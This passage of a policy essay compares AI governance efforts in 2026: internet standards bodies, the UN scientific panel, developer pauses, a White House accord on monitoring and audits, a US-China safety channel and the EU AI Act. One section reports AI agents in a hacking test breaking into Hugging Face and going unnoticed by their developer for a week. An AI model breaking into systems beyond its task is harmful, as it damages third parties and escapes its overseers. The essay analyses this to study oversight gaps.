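Agent protocols could still help with a severe risk. A shared format could require each agent to prove whose it is, limit what it may do and keep a record of its actions, which would make compliance much easier to check. But these measures work only on agents that use the protocol, so they would not stop an agent that breaks into a computer without using it.

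### What the internet bodies are doing about AI

The IETF has taken on narrow problems that fit its skills. Since 1994, website owners have used a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, which pages not to collect. The IETF published a formal specification in 2022, which makes clear that the file is a request and does not block access. AI developers now use crawlers to gather training data, and many owners would let a search engine collect their pages but not an AI developer.

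In 2025, the IETF set up a working group to let owners express that difference. The group missed its August 2025 target because participants could not agree on how to define the various uses. Agreement is harder here than in most IETF work because publishers and AI developers want opposite things. A crawler that ignores the owner's wishes also gets more data than one that respects them, so the standard faces a smaller version of the competitive pressure in the race to build AI.

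Another IETF group is working on digital signatures that crawlers and agents can use to prove their identity. This has better prospects, because a website has content that developers want and can block any crawler that does not identify itself. No single website owner has much power, but if many large sites required signatures, honest developers would soon provide them.

In a March 2026 post, *Artificial Intelligence and the Work of ICANN*, ICANN said that AI does not change its mission (ICANN, 2026). Gaetano (2026), writing on a mailing list for individual users, also thought that whether to govern AI was probably outside ICANN's scope, though he saw a resemblance to the older question of whether to govern the internet. This restraint is consistent with ICANN's bylaws.

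ICANN studies how AI affects domain names. Its security advisers have a working group on the subject, and in a session recorded by ICANN (2026), one adviser described how both attackers and defenders can use AI. Some participants doubt that ICANN can keep up. At a March 2026 meeting with the Board, transcribed by ICANN (2026), a speaker for business users said that abuse happens within hours or days, while ICANN's policies take years to develop. The speaker expected AI to speed up abuse and warned that the system would be overwhelmed unless the gap in speed narrowed.

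AI may also affect how open bodies make decisions. ICANN received a request to allow AI agents in its online meetings. In his reply, Jeffrey (2026) asked whether the request covered any outside agent or one approved tool, and whether it was meant for people with disabilities or for everyone. An agent that takes notes for a deaf participant would make meetings more open. But rough consensus requires people to answer objections, and one company could use agents to submit thousands of plausible ones. From its first day, an open body governing AI would need a way to prevent this.

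The Internet Governance Forum, which can discuss any topic but has no power to make decisions, has taken up AI most eagerly. Kleinwächter writes on CircleID that nearly half the sessions at its 2025 meeting dealt with AI. The Kenyan hosts of the December 2026 meeting proposed the theme "Governing the Future of Intelligence". In DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026), Kleinwächter reports that some members of the forum's advisory group objected to the word "governing" because it sounded too much like "government".

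### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The UN has created two bodies for AI, and both leave out military uses. One, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members, whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026 from more than 2,600 applicants. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, lead the panel. It is to write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, based on scientific evidence. DENIC says it is modelled on the UN's climate panel.

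The panel's members serve as individual experts, so companies and civil society groups have no seats. This should make the panel more independent than a council of delegates, though states appointed the members and some are close to those in power. The Russian member, for example, runs the AI research institute of Sberbank, a state-controlled bank. Seven members come from Africa, a much larger share than in most technical bodies. No member is an internet governance specialist except Ressa, who helped lead a panel of the Internet Governance Forum, so very little of that field's experience has reached AI governance.

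The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting at which governments discuss the panel's findings with other stakeholders. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to Kakkar and colleagues, its purpose was to discuss cooperation and share good practice among officials, companies and civil society. Its four themes were the opportunities and effects of AI, unequal access, safety, and human rights. The first round of online consultations alone drew 368 requests to speak. But the meeting had only two days to cover severe risks and three other large subjects, and it had no power to adopt rules.

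The UN panel and dialogue can do only the first of the five tasks. Even for that task, the panel's mandate doesn't oblige developers to let it examine their models. It will mostly depend on what developers publish, and models change considerably between annual reports. A respected report could still be valuable, because a panel with members from many countries is more likely to persuade governments that distrust American companies.

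The United States voted against the panel's appointment. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told a summit in New Delhi that month that the administration totally rejects global governance of AI. Two professors at American universities sit on the panel anyway. The General Assembly will review both bodies in autumn 2027 and decide how they will continue.

Governments that dislike the UN's approach can turn to other forums. Kleinwächter counted seven platforms for discussing AI rules, counting a letter from the Pope as one, with little connection between them. China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai, but a year after the announcement its membership and mandate were still unclear. The G7, a group of rich democracies, has a voluntary code under which developers publish reports on how they manage risk, but some developers have chosen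 not to take part.

### When AI agents broke into other people's systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which tests AI models, investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) calls the incident the most notable of a recent wave of break-ins by AI systems acting on their own.

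The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face itself disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI, which could stop the agents responsible, says in its technical report that it worked out they were probably its own on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and only then moved to contain them.

Hugging Face could defend its own machines but could not switch off the attacking agents. OpenAI could, because it controlled them. A court or a government might have ordered OpenAI to act, but someone would first have had to identify OpenAI as the company in control. The internet governance bodies played no part, and suspending a domain name would not have stopped the agents.

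This emergency was fairly easy to handle because the agents had one owner, which wanted to stop them and could. If thieves had copied the model to several countries, nobody could have ordered every host to stop it, or even known where all the copies were. The Conficker volunteers at least knew which domain names they had to block.

After the attack, outside researchers examined what the agents had done and published their findings about six weeks later. This helped with the first task and did not require a treaty. Aviation investigators do the same after a crash, but they have a legal right to the wreckage, whereas outside investigators of an AI incident normally see only what the developer agrees to show them.

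### Pauses and invited inspectors

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training or testing after incidents in 2026. The simplest race model would not have predicted this, because a pause gives rivals time to catch up and no regulator had ordered one. The companies may have feared a worse accident, lawsuits or new laws, and some of their staff were surely worried about the danger itself. A company also loses less by pausing when its main competitor has had a similar accident and is pausing too.

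Developers will sometimes pause voluntarily, and they can do it faster than any outside body could make them. But each company decided for itself what to stop, for how long, and what would count as safe enough to start again. A company under more financial pressure could look at the same evidence and continue. One developer's pause also doesn't restrict another developer's model.

Both companies have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company instead of testing a finished model from a distance. This could help with two of the five tasks, because these evaluators could learn about a dangerous ability during training and check that the company deploys the same model that it tested.

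American nuclear plants have a similar arrangement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant, stations its own inspectors at every plant, and they can walk in on the operators at any time. An evaluator invited by an AI developer can report a problem to the developer, but the pledge does not give anyone outside the company the power to act on the report. The pledge's value will depend on whether evaluators can publish their findings without the company's approval, and whether the company can send them away.

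### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. They promised four layers of control:

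- monitoring during training and use, to detect dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry and to keep models from entering other systems
- an internal team that checks whether this monitoring works and fixes faults
- an outside auditor that checks both
- an independent committee of the company's board, which reads the audits and makes sure that managers act on them

The design is sensible because each layer checks the one before it, and it is more specific than most international statements on AI. On 3 December, the companies met officials and agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January.

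Under these dates, the auditors are due a month before the standards they are supposed to audit against. Each company also chooses and pays its own auditor. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but in the United States a public board inspects those auditors and can bar them from the work. The AI auditors have no such supervisor, and a strict auditor could lose its client to a lenient one.

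The accord cannot be enforced, as Baker Botts points out, and Trump called it "morally binding". If an auditor found that a company had released a dangerous model, the company's own directors would decide what to do. Nvidia signed the accord and might have been able to help enforce it, because it designs most of the chips used to train large models. But none of the four layers calls for Nvidia to stop supplying a company that breaks its promises.

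The government may add some pressure later. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating several AI companies and can compel testimony and documents. A company that publicly promises an audit but does not carry it out might be deceiving its customers, so existing law could make the promise partly enforceable. The law would punish only the false statement, though, and a company could avoid the risk by promising less.

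A new federal group, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation in October. It plans to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Consumers and civil society groups may influence the report, but they did not sign the accord and have no vote on whether the companies have kept it.

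At the December meeting, officials also repeated the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, which DNSSEC and HTTPS depend on. The IETF has decades of experience in judging such threats in the open, but the White House listed only officials and the six companies as taking part in the meeting.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

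Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two governments would alert each other directly to serious incidents, and that he expected them to compare methods of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

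This addresses a weakness that no multistakeholder body could fix. If agents from one country attacked a power grid in the other, the victim might take it for a deliberate act of war, and a quick message from the right official could prevent disastrous retaliation. The two governments can also give orders to the companies on their territory, which include most of the developers that matter.

The channel is still mostly an intention. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. To send an alert, a government would also have to admit that one of its own developers had lost control of a model. The Hugging Face case suggests it might not learn of the loss until a week later.

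Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Chinese state media gave a vaguer account, in which Xi called for coordination on safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The two accounts are compatible, but neither describes how to check compliance, and Bessent's wording would allow a human to approve each of a machine's recommendations within seconds.

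On the same trip, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reported. This position is consistent with a bargain between two governments, since either can end it. But it rules out a treaty body for now, and probably any new international body with power over American developers.

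The talks also took place during a contest over chips. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, including chips they rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the less advanced Nvidia chips it could still buy, because it was trying to build its own. The US government therefore controls a chokepoint in AI, but it is using that control to stay ahead of a rival rather than to stop dangerous training anywhere. China is trying to escape that control, as theory predicts.

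### Laws with penalties

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a binding rule. Developers that want to sell the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must evaluate them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. It can also demand documents, run its own evaluation and order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market.

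The details are in a code of practice published in 2025, whose drafting process is relevant to proposals for an ICANN for AI. Independent experts wrote it over several drafts, and nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments sent comments or attended meetings. Developers that sign the code promise, among other things, to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused. Companies that refuse must still obey the law but can try to show compliance in another way.

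Much of the detail came from an open process, and a public authority enforces it. This is close to the combination Charles Mok suggested, and it has already produced rules that apply to the largest developers. But the experts chose which of the participants' comments to accept, and the Commission decided whether the result was good enough.

The law is weakest in an emergency, because the code gives a developer up to five days to report a serious security breach, including the theft of a model. Even if the developer noticed a theft at once, copies could be anywhere by the time the Commission heard about it. The law also applies mainly to models offered in Europe, so it may not reach a developer that trains and tests a model privately in another country. It does not cover military systems.

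California passed a milder law in 2025. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must disclose how much they used outside evaluators but do not have to use any. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies that raise billions from investors.

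### How the efforts compare on the five tasks

| Effort | Assess the danger | Set a binding rule | Check compliance | Stop those who refuse | Act in time in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent protocols | Research on flaws in the formats | No | Little so far | No | Can publish a fix |
| UN panel and dialogue | Annual report | No | No | No | No |
| Developers' pauses and invited evaluators | Yes, inside willing companies | No | As far as the company allows | No | Can stop their own systems once they notice |
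| White House accord | Internal monitoring | No | Auditors hired by the companies | No | Left to each company |
| US–China dialogue | Plans to compare tests | No | No | No | Warning channel, procedure unclear |
| EU AI Act | Developers' tests, with outside evaluators under the code | Yes, for models sold in the EU | Can demand documents and test models | Fines and withdrawal from the EU market | Reports due within days |

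Almost every effort addresses the first task in some way, but only the law seriously addresses the fourth, and it applies only within Europe.

### Is any of it multistakeholder?

Milton Mueller objected that the word "multistakeholder" hides who decides. Judged by who decides, few of these efforts are multistakeholder. Anyone can contribute code to MCP, but employees of eight companies run it. Companies and civil society can speak in the UN dialogue, but states decide whether it continues. The White House accord is between a government and six companies, and the channel with China is between two governments.

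The IETF's work on crawlers is the closest that AI governance has come to the multistakeholder model. Publishers, AI developers and independent engineers take part on equal terms, and none can overrule the others. Crawlers will be able to ignore the resulting standard. Nobody has given a similarly open group any power over the training or release of a frontier model, and the two largest AI powers show no sign of wanting to do so.

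The code of practice suggests a more modest way for outsiders to influence AI rules. Its participants had no power to bind anyone, but they helped write rules that the EU now applies to companies from California. They had influence because a law already existed and needed details. In Washington, where no such law exists, the companies are writing the minimum standards for their own controls.
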